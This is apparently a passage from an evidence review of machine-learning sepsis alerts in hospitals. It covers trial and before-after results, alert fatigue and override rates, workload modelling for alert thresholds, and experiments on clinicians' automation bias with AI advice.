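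A trial in four children's emergency departments found no benefit. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes machine-learning models that screened children for high risk of shock on arrival and again two hours later. Of 200,354 visits, the researchers analysed the 1,331 in which clinicians were concerned about sepsis. With the alert, 39.0% of children received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour, compared with 38.9% without it. The number who went into shock did not clearly change either, although the trial was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Clinicians still considered the tool valuable and the departments were using it six months later, which suggests that staff approval is poor evidence that an alert works.

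*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, another randomised trial, tested a way to reduce delays in care after clinicians had already suspected sepsis. Software monitored whether patients were receiving the recommended tests and treatments within three hours and paged clinicians when care was at risk of missing that deadline. Among 1,377 patients whose care was at risk, 22.7% received the full set of care with paging and 17.1% without it. Mortality was almost identical, at 8.4% with paging and 8.3% without it.

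Columbia University has run a larger trial, SEPTIC, at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospitals. It tested one alert for nurses and another for prescribers, both based on the older inflammation criteria for sepsis. BiotechHunter's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* lists an enrolment of 25,668, and its *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* lists 12,284 more. According to Syfrah, a trial directory, patients do not qualify for the prescriber alert if someone has already ordered sepsis treatment. SEPTIC can therefore test whether an alert helps when it gives the prescriber new information. The study ended in July 2024, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

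### What the trials show when combined

*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven randomised trials with 3,409 septic patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alert, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. In the four trials that reported time to antibiotics, patients received them about five minutes sooner on average. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend screening, although the main international sepsis guideline strongly recommends it. Their search ended in June 2024, before the SCREEN results came out.

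*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis that also included non-randomised studies, found a 19% lower risk of death (interval 9% to 29%). The two central estimates are close. The second has a narrower interval because it includes more studies, but adding studies with the same bias doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

The trials did not show a clear benefit, but they were also too small to rule one out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 15% to 12.75%, a simple trial would need about 7,400 septic patients, more than twice the number in all seven trials together.

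Yin and colleagues looked at alerts for any deterioration, not only sepsis, and included SCREEN in one of their analyses. The odds of death were 14% lower with rule-based alerts and 23% higher with predictive models, but the intervals around both estimates included substantial benefit and harm. They rated their confidence in every comparison as very low and found no trial that directly compared the two kinds of alert. Hospitals therefore have no good evidence that paying for machine learning will save more patients than using a simple rule.

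### Comparing a hospital with its own past

Most hospitals cannot run a large trial, so they compare results before and after an alert goes live, but other things change at the same time. *Impact of a Sepsis Quality Improvement Initiative on Clinical and Operational Outcomes* describes an 800-bed hospital in Baton Rouge that began a sepsis improvement programme in July 2022. The hospital added alerts in April 2023, one of them driven by Epic's model, and that August it introduced a new blood test with its own treatment pathways and staff training. If deaths fell afterwards, a before-and-after comparison could not show how much of the fall was due to the alerts.

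Boussina and colleagues (2024) conducted one of the better studies of this type, on COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego. They followed 6,217 septic patients in two emergency departments, over 705 days before launch and 145 days after. They used the earlier period to estimate what mortality would have been without the alert, adjusting for differences between patients. Actual mortality was 1.9 percentage points below the estimate, a relative fall of 17%. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended care was 5 percentage points higher than expected.

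The period after the launch was under five months, while the earlier one included two years of the pandemic. The extra sepsis labels that follow live alerts can distort a score's measured PPV, and they can also make mortality appear to fall. Suppose that 11 of 100 septic patients die, and that alerts add 20 milder patients, all of whom survive. Mortality falls from 11% to 9.2%, a drop about the size of the COMPOSER result, although the same 11 people died. There is no evidence that this happened in San Diego, but the study design cannot fully exclude it.

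Researchers in northwest London avoided this problem by comparing patients who triggered an alert that staff could see with patients who triggered the same alert when it was hidden. *Digital innovation in healthcare* describes the algorithm behind the alert, which was built into the hospitals' EHR. It uses bedside observations and blood results, and recalculates whenever staff enter new observations. In their 2020 study, Honeyford and colleagues analysed deaths among 21,183 patients. The odds of death were 24% lower when the alert was visible, and patients who needed antibiotics were more likely to receive them within an hour. The hospitals had introduced the alert in phases but not in random order, so a general improvement in sepsis care over the same period could account for part of the difference.

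The most favourable but least convincing result comes from *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint covering 101,138 inpatient encounters in one health system that used Epic's model. From late August to late December 2024, when clinicians could see the scores, mortality among all inpatients was 1.21%, compared with the 1.82% predicted by a model trained on the period before the scores were visible.

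That is a fall of one third in all inpatient deaths, including deaths from strokes, cancer and heart attacks. A sepsis alert is unlikely to have caused that. Encounters also fell, from about 195 a day in the earlier period to about 111 a day once the alert was live, which suggests the two groups contained different kinds of patients. The later period ended in December, so it missed most of the winter. The alert may have helped some patients, but these figures cannot show how many.

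### TREWS and the patients whose alerts nobody confirmed

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, is probably the best-known machine-learning alert for sepsis. It prompts a clinician to evaluate the patient and record whether sepsis is likely. Adams and colleagues (2022) monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before their first antibiotic. Excluding patients whom clinicians were already treating strengthened the study.

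The researchers then compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert was confirmed later or not at all. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation, a relative difference of about 19%. All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study has no comparison group for whom the alert stayed silent. Hadweh and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe the result as rare prospective evidence that an AI alert can improve outcomes.

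Clinicians also had reasons for confirming some alerts and not others. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 septic patients, 600 have typical signs and a 10% risk of death, while 400 have confusing signs and a 20% risk. Clinicians confirm the alert for 480 of the typical patients but only 120 of the confusing ones, and confirming it does not affect survival.

| | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---:|---:|
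| Typical signs | 48 of 480 die | 12 of 120 die |
| Confusing signs | 24 of 120 die | 56 of 280 die |
| All patients | 72 of 600 die (12%) | 68 of 400 die (17%) |

The confirmed patients do 5 points better even though confirmation has no effect. The bias can also favor the unconfirmed patients, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. Timing also affects the comparison, because a patient who dies two hours after the alert, before anyone has confirmed it, counts as unconfirmed unless the researchers exclude such early deaths.

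Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were. In the invented example, the adjustment would remove the false benefit completely if the EHR recorded which patients had confusing signs. But physicians also use some information that is not in the EHR, such as how the patient looks or what a relative has just said. An understaffed ward may also confirm alerts late and give worse care in other ways.

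Reviewers have been cautious about the result. Al-Juhani and colleagues rated the analysis at high risk of bias, although their checklist was designed for studies of prediction models and is not ideal for comparing outcomes. Taj and colleagues chose not to combine the TREWS and COMPOSER mortality figures, because the TREWS figure depends on what clinicians did after the alert, while the COMPOSER figure compares two periods.

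News reports in May 2026 said that the FDA had cleared TREWS. Clearance usually means that the agency considers a product as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Manufacturers of software that detects a disease normally submit evidence of its accuracy, and they do not generally have to show that it reduces deaths. Clearance would allow the company to market TREWS for its stated use, but it would not settle the doubts about the 3.3 points. It also applies to a particular version, which may differ from the one in the 2022 study. A buyer should compare the intended patients, test data and version in the FDA's public device database with what the vendor plans to install.

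### Counting lives saved

Scientific American reported that the research suggested TREWS had led to earlier diagnosis and lower mortality. It also reported that Suchi Saria, who led the work, had founded Bayesian Health, a company that developed the system further. This commercial interest is a reason to want a trial by people who do not sell the product, though it does not make the findings wrong.

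Hospitals and vendors usually calculate "lives saved" by multiplying a difference in mortality by a number of patients. The result can change completely depending on which difference they use. In the SCREEN figures, the published adjusted estimate is one death avoided for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 lives saved across the 29,442 patients who had the alert. The raw mortality rates give about 13 more deaths than expected among the same patients.

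The adjusted figure is the better of the two, but 143 prevented deaths is a lot for the changes in care that the researchers measured. Staff gave fluids within 12 hours to 14.4% of the 4,299 patients who triggered a visible alert, compared with 6.8% of those who triggered a silent one, a difference of about 330 patients. The alert would have had to prevent one death for every two or three of these extra patients, unless it also helped in other ways, such as closer attention from nurses or earlier antibiotics.

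The designs support different claims, and a hospital can hold a vendor to the appropriate one.

| Evidence | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | Mortality was lower after adjustment in one large trial of a simple rule | Any sepsis alert will cut deaths by 15% |
| MetroHealth trial | Antibiotics came sooner with an alert and a pharmacist | Epic's model alone saves lives |
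| COMPOSER, northwest London | Mortality was lower than expected after the alert appeared | The alert caused the whole difference |
| TREWS | Patients with promptly confirmed alerts did better | Patients with alerts did better than patients without them |
| Epic preprint | Outcomes were better in the four months after launch | The alert prevented a third of inpatient deaths |

### Antibiotic use and other harms

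Few studies measured harm as carefully as benefit. SCREEN is the main exception, and its results are mixed. Patients with the alert needed fewer drugs to raise their blood pressure and had fewer new resistant infections. But 4.5% of them started dialysis, compared with 3.6% of patients without it. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest or sudden collapse rose from 0.6% to 1.0%, and infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics, rose from 0.5% to 0.6%. All three increases remained after adjustment.

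Extra antibiotics could explain the gut infections. Among patients who triggered the alert, 80.8% of those on wards with visible alerts received new antibiotics during their stay, compared with 72.2% on silent wards. But both groups averaged almost the same number of antibiotic-free days over the whole trial. More fluids might have harmed some patients' kidneys, or physicians paying closer attention might have started dialysis sooner. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations, and the pandemic may account for some of the increase.

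In the paging trial, about 69% of patients in both groups had no bacteria in any culture, and clinicians stopped antibiotics early in about a third. Negative cultures do not rule out sepsis, but these figures suggest that many patients already receive antibiotics they may not need. The pages did not noticeably increase that number. In the Epic preprint, antibiotic use was lower than predicted (43.5% of encounters, compared with 47.0%), but the doubts about the preprint's mortality figure apply here too.

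None of these results show what happens to antibiotic resistance across a hospital over several years. Most of the studies also don't report allergic reactions, or what happened to patients without sepsis while their nurse was responding to another patient's false alarm.

### Every alert went to a person

In all of these studies, the software gave information to staff, and clinicians decided on the drugs.

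| Study | Who received the alert | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | Nurses and the medical team | They acknowledged it and assessed the patient |
| Thai trial | Emergency department staff | They decided whether to treat for sepsis |
| MetroHealth trial | Emergency clinicians and a pharmacist | A clinician ordered any antibiotic |
| Children's trial | Emergency clinicians | They decided whether to treat |
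| Paging trial | Clinicians treating suspected sepsis | They ordered the missing tests or treatments |
| TREWS | Clinicians | They evaluated the patient and confirmed or rejected sepsis |
| COMPOSER | Nurses | They assessed the patient and involved a physician |
| Northwest London | Clinicians using the EHR | They reviewed the patient and decided on treatment |
| Epic preprint | Clinicians who could see the score | They decided what to do |

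None of these studies compared a prompt with an automatic order, so they do not support the argument, sometimes made by advocates of automatic ordering, that removing the wait for a clinician would improve results further. In TREWS, the patients with better outcomes were those whom a clinician had judged to have sepsis. Automatic orders would also reach flagged patients whose alerts clinicians had rejected.

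SCREEN gives supporters of an automatic first dose a better argument. Clinicians gave new antibiotics to 3,473 of the patients with visible alerts, or about four-fifths, so an automatic dose would have added only 826 patients. But the 3,473 could include patients who received antibiotics three days after the alert, for a different infection.

How much time automation could save also differs between departments. In the Thai trial, 60% of patients without the alert already received antibiotics within an hour, so automation could save little time there. Delays may be much longer on a ward at night. A fair test would randomise such wards to a prompt alone or a prompt with blood tests and a draft order already prepared, and would count unnecessary antibiotics as carefully as deaths. If preparing the order removed most of the avoidable delay, there would be little reason to let software sign it.

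## Limiting alerts so that clinicians still read them

The sepsis alerts in those studies could help only if someone read them, and hospital staff dismiss most of the alerts they receive. At two Duke hospitals, nurses received alerts based on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which assigns points to routine bedside measurements and adds them up. Amusa and colleagues report that the alert appeared 175,357 times, sometimes more than 100 times in a day for one patient. Nurses ignored 86% of these alerts, and the researchers found no clear effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care.

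A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it without following it. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from receiving many unhelpful alerts. Most research on overrides and alert fatigue is about drug alerts, such as warnings about allergies or drug interactions, which ordering software has shown for decades.

### How often clinicians override drug alerts

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4,446,730 alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where clinicians overrode 95% of them and gave no reason in 37.7% of cases. Inpatient orders produced 323 alerts per 100 drugs, compared with 38 for outpatient orders. At the inpatient rate, a physician who orders five drugs for a new patient can expect about 16 alerts.

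*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but older studies found similar rates. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that overrides of allergy alerts at two academic medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The override rate was lower in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covered 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care between 2009 and 2011. Clinicians accepted 40% of those alerts, possibly because the practices had already screened out many unimportant ones.

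Some published override rates are probably too low. Software usually counts an alert as accepted if the physician cancels the order, even if the physician enters the same order again a few minutes later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found many such cases and counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

### When an override is the right decision

A high override rate may mean that clinicians are careless, or that the alerts are poor and clinicians are right to dismiss them. For example, a physician is right to override a penicillin allergy warning if the patient has since taken penicillin safely. Reviewers have to read the patients' charts to distinguish good overrides from careless ones.

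Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected 23 studies, most of which had reviewers judge whether overrides were appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Override rates alone tell us little about whether clinicians were right to override. In one of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, outpatient clinicians overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about kidney function, but reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. For every 1,000 alerts of each type, there were about 62 inappropriate overrides for allergies and 686 for kidney function.

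Inappropriate overrides hurt patients. Five of the 23 studies looked for injuries from drugs, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. But whether an override counts as justified depends partly on the reviewers. In many studies, they accept "will monitor" as a good reason. That doesn't show that anyone monitored the patient, and O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that this common answer reveals little about whether fatigue was involved.

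The same caution applies to sepsis alerts. If a score has a PPV of 12%, a clinician who never makes a mistake will reject 88% of its alerts. The 86% at Duke therefore doesn't by itself show that the nurses were fatigued, although the number of repeats makes fatigue likely.

### Too many alerts, or too many wrong ones

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Researchers often infer fatigue from high override rates without showing that anyone's attention declined.

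The two main explanations for such a decline are overload, in which each additional alert leaves less time and attention for the others, and distrust, in which clinicians learn that a particular alert is usually wrong. Suppose a hospital deletes half of its drug-interaction alerts and leaves its sepsis alert unchanged. Staff should respond better to the sepsis alert if overload was the problem, but if they distrust that alert, their response should stay the same until its PPV improves.

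*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes "probability matching", in which people act on a signal about as often as it proves correct. Clinicians may do the same with alerts. With a PPV of 12%, they would then act on roughly one alert in eight. Unless they could tell which alerts were correct, they would leave most of the flagged septic patients without a response.

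Ancker and colleagues analyzed records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who had received 326,203 drug alerts and 1,266,325 reminders about matters such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. After overriding a drug alert, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year.

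These results fit both explanations, since repeated alerts add to the total and seldom contain anything new. Other results from the study are evidence against simple overload. Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept alerts, and those who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The researchers suspect that this last result is due to patients who take many drugs. The study compared clinicians with one another, so it cannot show how one clinician would react to a change in the number of alerts.

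Whether people simply get used to an alert is also uncertain. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found an early peak and decline in only one, for flu vaccination, probably because patients had received the vaccine elsewhere. They cite an earlier study in which response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite two studies that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

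Interviews suggest that both explanations are partly right. Participants in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described reading an alert carefully the first time, then recognising it and dismissing it without noticing which drugs it named. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston said of the sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Deleting other alerts would probably not fix this distrust.

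Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. Similar rates would point to fatigue, while large differences would suggest that clinicians misjudge certain alerts or that those alerts are badly designed. But a large difference would also appear if clinicians distrusted a single alert, so the hospital needs to know that alert's positive predictive value before it blames the staff.

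### Ways to send fewer alerts

**Removing old alerts** has the best evidence. A randomised trial in nine intensive care units limited interaction alerts to high-risk drug combinations. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that patients then received 12% fewer of these combinations. This is stronger evidence than a lower override rate because the trial measured what patients were given.

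An override rate can fall even when clinicians respond to alerts as they did before. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' overrides fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists had overridden 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital then removed 500 that nobody ever accepted, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, which is also 86%. They would still save time because they would have fewer alerts to read.

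Some alerts need to be fixed, not removed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that was meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Another alert, about suicide risk, relied on old diagnoses in the patient's problem list and gave the nurse no way to act on the warning.

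A higher alert threshold should reduce both overload and distrust, but the system would miss more cases. Amusa and colleagues think low thresholds and a poor fit with nurses' work were among the reasons nurses at Duke ignored the NEWS alert.

**A passive display**, such as a coloured field on a dashboard, doesn't interrupt anyone, but staff can easily miss it. It may not prevent alert fatigue either. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) reports that whether clinicians followed a passive alert about depression was strongly associated with how many alerts they had received over the past quarter. A passive display is better suited to listing patients to discuss on the morning round than to warning that a patient's blood pressure is falling.

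**Tiering alerts by urgency** reserves interruptions for the most serious cases. For example, a moderate sepsis score might add the patient to a worklist, while a high score with low blood pressure might page a clinician. Some of the Brigham clinicians said they would accept a more prominent alert, or more false alarms, if the danger was serious. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes tiered alerts as feasible in single-site studies. This is weaker evidence than the intensive care trial provides for removing alerts.

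Sending one alert per episode and pausing alerts after a review prevents repeats. If a physician has examined a patient and found no sepsis, another alert 15 minutes later from nearly the same data is unlikely to help. The software should end the pause early if important new information arrives, such as a large rise in the score or a new fall in blood pressure. It should also distinguish a review from a dismissal, because if any click started a 12-hour pause, one careless click could silence alerts about a deteriorating patient all night. A recorded bedside review could start the long pause, while a dismissal without a review could start a much shorter one. A hospital can test different pause lengths on the data from its silent run and count the septic patients whose alerts would have come late.

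The software can also withhold alerts for patients who are already receiving sepsis treatment, as the prescriber alert in the SEPTIC trial does.

**Routing alerts to a nurse or a central team** spares physicians the false alarms, but the nurse or team still has to deal with them. Nurses received the alerts from both COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, and NEWS at Duke. Each nurse received about 1.65 COMPOSER alerts a month, and Amusa and colleagues report that nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly and usually accepted them. The two hospitals and tools differ in many other ways, but the contrast with Duke suggests that choosing the right recipient is not enough if the alert appears too often.

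A central team, such as the rapid-response nurses who watch the Sepsis Watch dashboard at Duke, can discard obvious false alarms before anyone interrupts the ward staff. The team has to work from the patient's record, though, and each call to a bedside nurse is another interruption. Clinicians have described the Duke arrangement favourably in interviews, but the published reports contain no figures on how often staff used it.

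### The workload on one ward

The figures in this example are invented. A medical ward admits 1,000 patients in 180 days, and 50 of them have sepsis. The ward has two 12-hour shifts a day, 360 in total, with five nurses on each. At night, one physician covers this ward and three identical ones. Each flagged patient triggers six alerts during their stay, spread evenly over day and night, and a proper review takes 10 minutes.

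At the middle threshold, the score flags 135 patients, including 40 with sepsis, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. The workload is then:

- Alerts on the ward: 135 × 6 = 810
- Alerts per shift: 810 ÷ 360 = 2.25, or 9 a night for the physician with four wards
- Review time per night: 9 × 10 = 90 minutes
- Review time per septic patient flagged: 810 × 10 ÷ 40 = about 203 minutes

The next table adds a lower and a higher threshold, and compares six alerts per flagged patient with one.

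| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patients flagged | 235 | 135 | 60 |
| Septic patients flagged | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| Septic patients missed | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| PPV | 19% | 30% | 50% |
| **Six alerts per patient** | | | |
| Alerts per physician per night | 15.7 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Minutes per septic patient flagged | 313 | 203 | 120 |
| **One alert per patient** | | | |
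| Alerts per physician per night | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Minutes per septic patient flagged | 52 | 34 | 20 |

With a low threshold and one alert per patient, the alerts take 26 minutes a night and identify 45 septic patients. With a high threshold and six alerts per patient, they take 40 minutes and identify 30. A hospital with too many alerts should therefore remove repeat alerts before it raises the threshold.

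Finding the last few patients takes more time per case than the average. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds five more septic patients but flags 100 more people. Even if each person triggers only one alert, the staff spend 1,000 more minutes on reviews, or 200 minutes for each additional case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the physician would have done with the time and whether the nurses would soon have noticed those five patients anyway.

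With a lower threshold, clinicians may even find fewer septic patients if the extra alerts make them stop reading. Suppose that, with one alert per patient, physicians properly review 90% of alerts at the high threshold but only 50% at the low one. They would find 27 septic patients at the high threshold and about 23 at the low one. They would find more at the low threshold only if they properly reviewed more than 60% of its alerts.

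If the alerts go to the patient's own nurse instead, a nurse who works 15 shifts a month receives about seven alerts in that month at the middle threshold with repeats, or about one without them. The rate without repeats is close to the 1.65 a month for COMPOSER.

One alert for a whole stay is too few. A patient the score flags on arrival may have mild pneumonia, then develop sepsis on the third day. If the rules for ending a pause bring the average to two alerts per flagged patient, the physician receives three a night at the middle threshold and spends about 68 minutes per septic patient. If clinicians were already treating half of those septic patients, the time per septic patient not already being treated doubles again, to 135 minutes.

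### When a click is no longer a decision

Alert fatigue can undo the separation between suggestions and orders even when the software enforces it. Physicians may start dismissing every sepsis alert by reflex, so their patients get no benefit from the score. They may also start accepting every alert by reflex, in which case the score effectively determines who receives antibiotics, even though a physician signs each order.

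The checks after acceptance also rely on alerts. Suppose the physician accepts the suggestion of piperacillin-tazobactam and the EHR displays a warning that the patient has had anaphylaxis after penicillin. If nine out of ten allergy warnings she sees are irrelevant, she may dismiss this one as quickly as the others. Reviewers at the two Saudi hospitals found that clinicians most often overrode allergy alerts inappropriately, which offers some support for this concern. Pharmacists are a second safeguard, but they receive many poor alerts too, as the 93% override rate before one hospital's clean-up suggests.

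The people who manage the sepsis score should count every alert its users receive, including those from other software. A sepsis alert that is tolerable on its own may be too much for a physician who has already dismissed 40 drug warnings that night.

### What to measure, and when to retire an alert

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* stresses that an override is not the same as fatigue. It recommends monitoring how many alerts each role receives, how quickly people respond, why they override and what happens to patients afterwards. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. Nobody has yet validated that measure, but a hospital can use it if it starts collecting the data when the alert goes live.

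| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Alerts of all kinds per clinician per shift | The number rises, or a few people receive most of them |
| Share of alerts that repeat an earlier one for the same patient | Repeats make up a quarter or more, as they did in the New York clinics |
| Time between display and response | Most people respond too quickly to have read the text |
| Share of responses that chart reviewers judge appropriate | The share falls from its baseline and stays low |
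| Accepted drug alerts followed by the same order within 48 hours | Clinicians are cancelling orders only to clear the screen |

The fourth measure is the most useful but takes the most work, because someone has to read charts. The sample should include accepted alerts as well as dismissed ones, or the reviewers will miss clinicians who accept every alert.

No trial has established when to retire an alert. A workable rule would give each alert a named owner and a review date no more than a year away. At the review, two clinicians read 100 randomly chosen overrides and a sample of accepted alerts, and then apply the following steps:

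1. If the alert appeared for the wrong patients or the wrong staff, repair it and review it again after three months.
2. If more than 10 of the 100 overrides were unjustified, keep the alert but change its wording, timing or recipient.
3. If at least 90 were justified and accepted alerts rarely changed anyone's care, hide the alert for three months while the software continues to log when it would have appeared.
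4. If reviewers then find no harm that the alert would probably have prevented, delete it.
5. If nobody has done the review by the due date, hide the alert until someone does, unless it warns of a potentially fatal error.

This rule is unsafe for rare but catastrophic errors. If reviewers find no harmful overrides in a sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 60 a month for an alert that clinicians override 2,000 times a month. An alert for penicillin anaphylaxis should therefore stay, even if clinicians rightly override most allergy warnings. The hospital can make it more specific by interrupting the physician only when the recorded reaction was severe and showing milder reactions as a note beside the order.

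## Making physician concurrence a real decision

A valid signature shows that a physician agreed to a suggestion, but she may have agreed without thinking about it. Automation bias makes this more likely, and the FDA describes two kinds of error it can cause. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice, for example by treating a patient for sepsis when bleeding is causing his low blood pressure. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

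Errors of omission are harder to find because they leave no alert to review. In the hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the score missed 10 of the 50 with sepsis. Suppose staff would normally notice 8 of those 10 themselves, but notice only 5 once they rely on the dashboard. Three more patients then go untreated, and none of them appears in the log of accepted and dismissed suggestions.

### How much wrong advice affects clinicians

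Most experiments on automation bias measure errors of commission by deliberately giving clinicians bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to estimate the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease in written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased model.

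*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, offered physicians advice from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could ignore the advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

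| Participants | Accuracy with standard or correct advice | Accuracy with biased or wrong advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| 457 US hospital clinicians (73.0% without AI) | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Radiologists with little experience | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists with moderate experience | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| 44 physicians in Pakistan (errors in half of the cases) | 84.9% | 73.3% |

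The last row probably understates the effect. The adjusted difference was 14 points across all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians scored about 28 points lower on those. The trial is small and not yet peer reviewed, but it is a reason not to rely on training alone. Experience helped the radiologists, although even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the advice was wrong.

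The figures from Jabbour and colleagues also give a rough idea of how often a model can be wrong before it does more harm than good. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. If a share *q* of patients gets biased advice, the model helps on average only when

2.9 × (1 − *q*) > 11.3 × *q*, or *q* < 20%.

A favourable average can hide serious harm to one group. If the model goes wrong only for patients over 80, who are a tenth of all patients, the hospital would still see a net gain while its oldest patients got worse diagnoses.

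Evidence from real consultations is somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But this test could easily miss a few copied errors, and the researchers had not planted any errors to see whether physicians would copy them.

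Clinicians also ignore good advice. In the trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Making clinicians more suspicious of every suggestion would therefore risk making them ignore more good advice.

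### What intensive care physicians did with sepsis advice

The AI Clinician, developed at Imperial College London, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients using reinforcement learning, a method that estimates which sequence of actions gives the best long-term result. *Artificial intelligence in health care* points out that specialists still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors, so a physician cannot check the advice against an agreed answer.

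Hadweh and colleagues note that mortality in past records was lower when physicians' decisions happened to match the system's recommendations, but that no prospective trial had confirmed a benefit. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for TREWS, because physicians may have departed from the recommended doses mainly in their most complicated patients.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each on a computer. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with an explanation. Fluid prescriptions differed from those made without advice by 90 ml an hour when doctors saw the AI's dose, and by 85 ml an hour when they also saw the explanation. Seeing other doctors' doses had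 a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Neither experience nor enthusiasm for AI reliably predicted how closely a doctor followed the system.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic experiment, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians assessed six patients, prescribed doses, saw the advice and could then revise the prescription. The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of using the AI Clinician's output. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two dangerous ones, which called for far too much or too little of a drug. The researchers also asked whether the physicians would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

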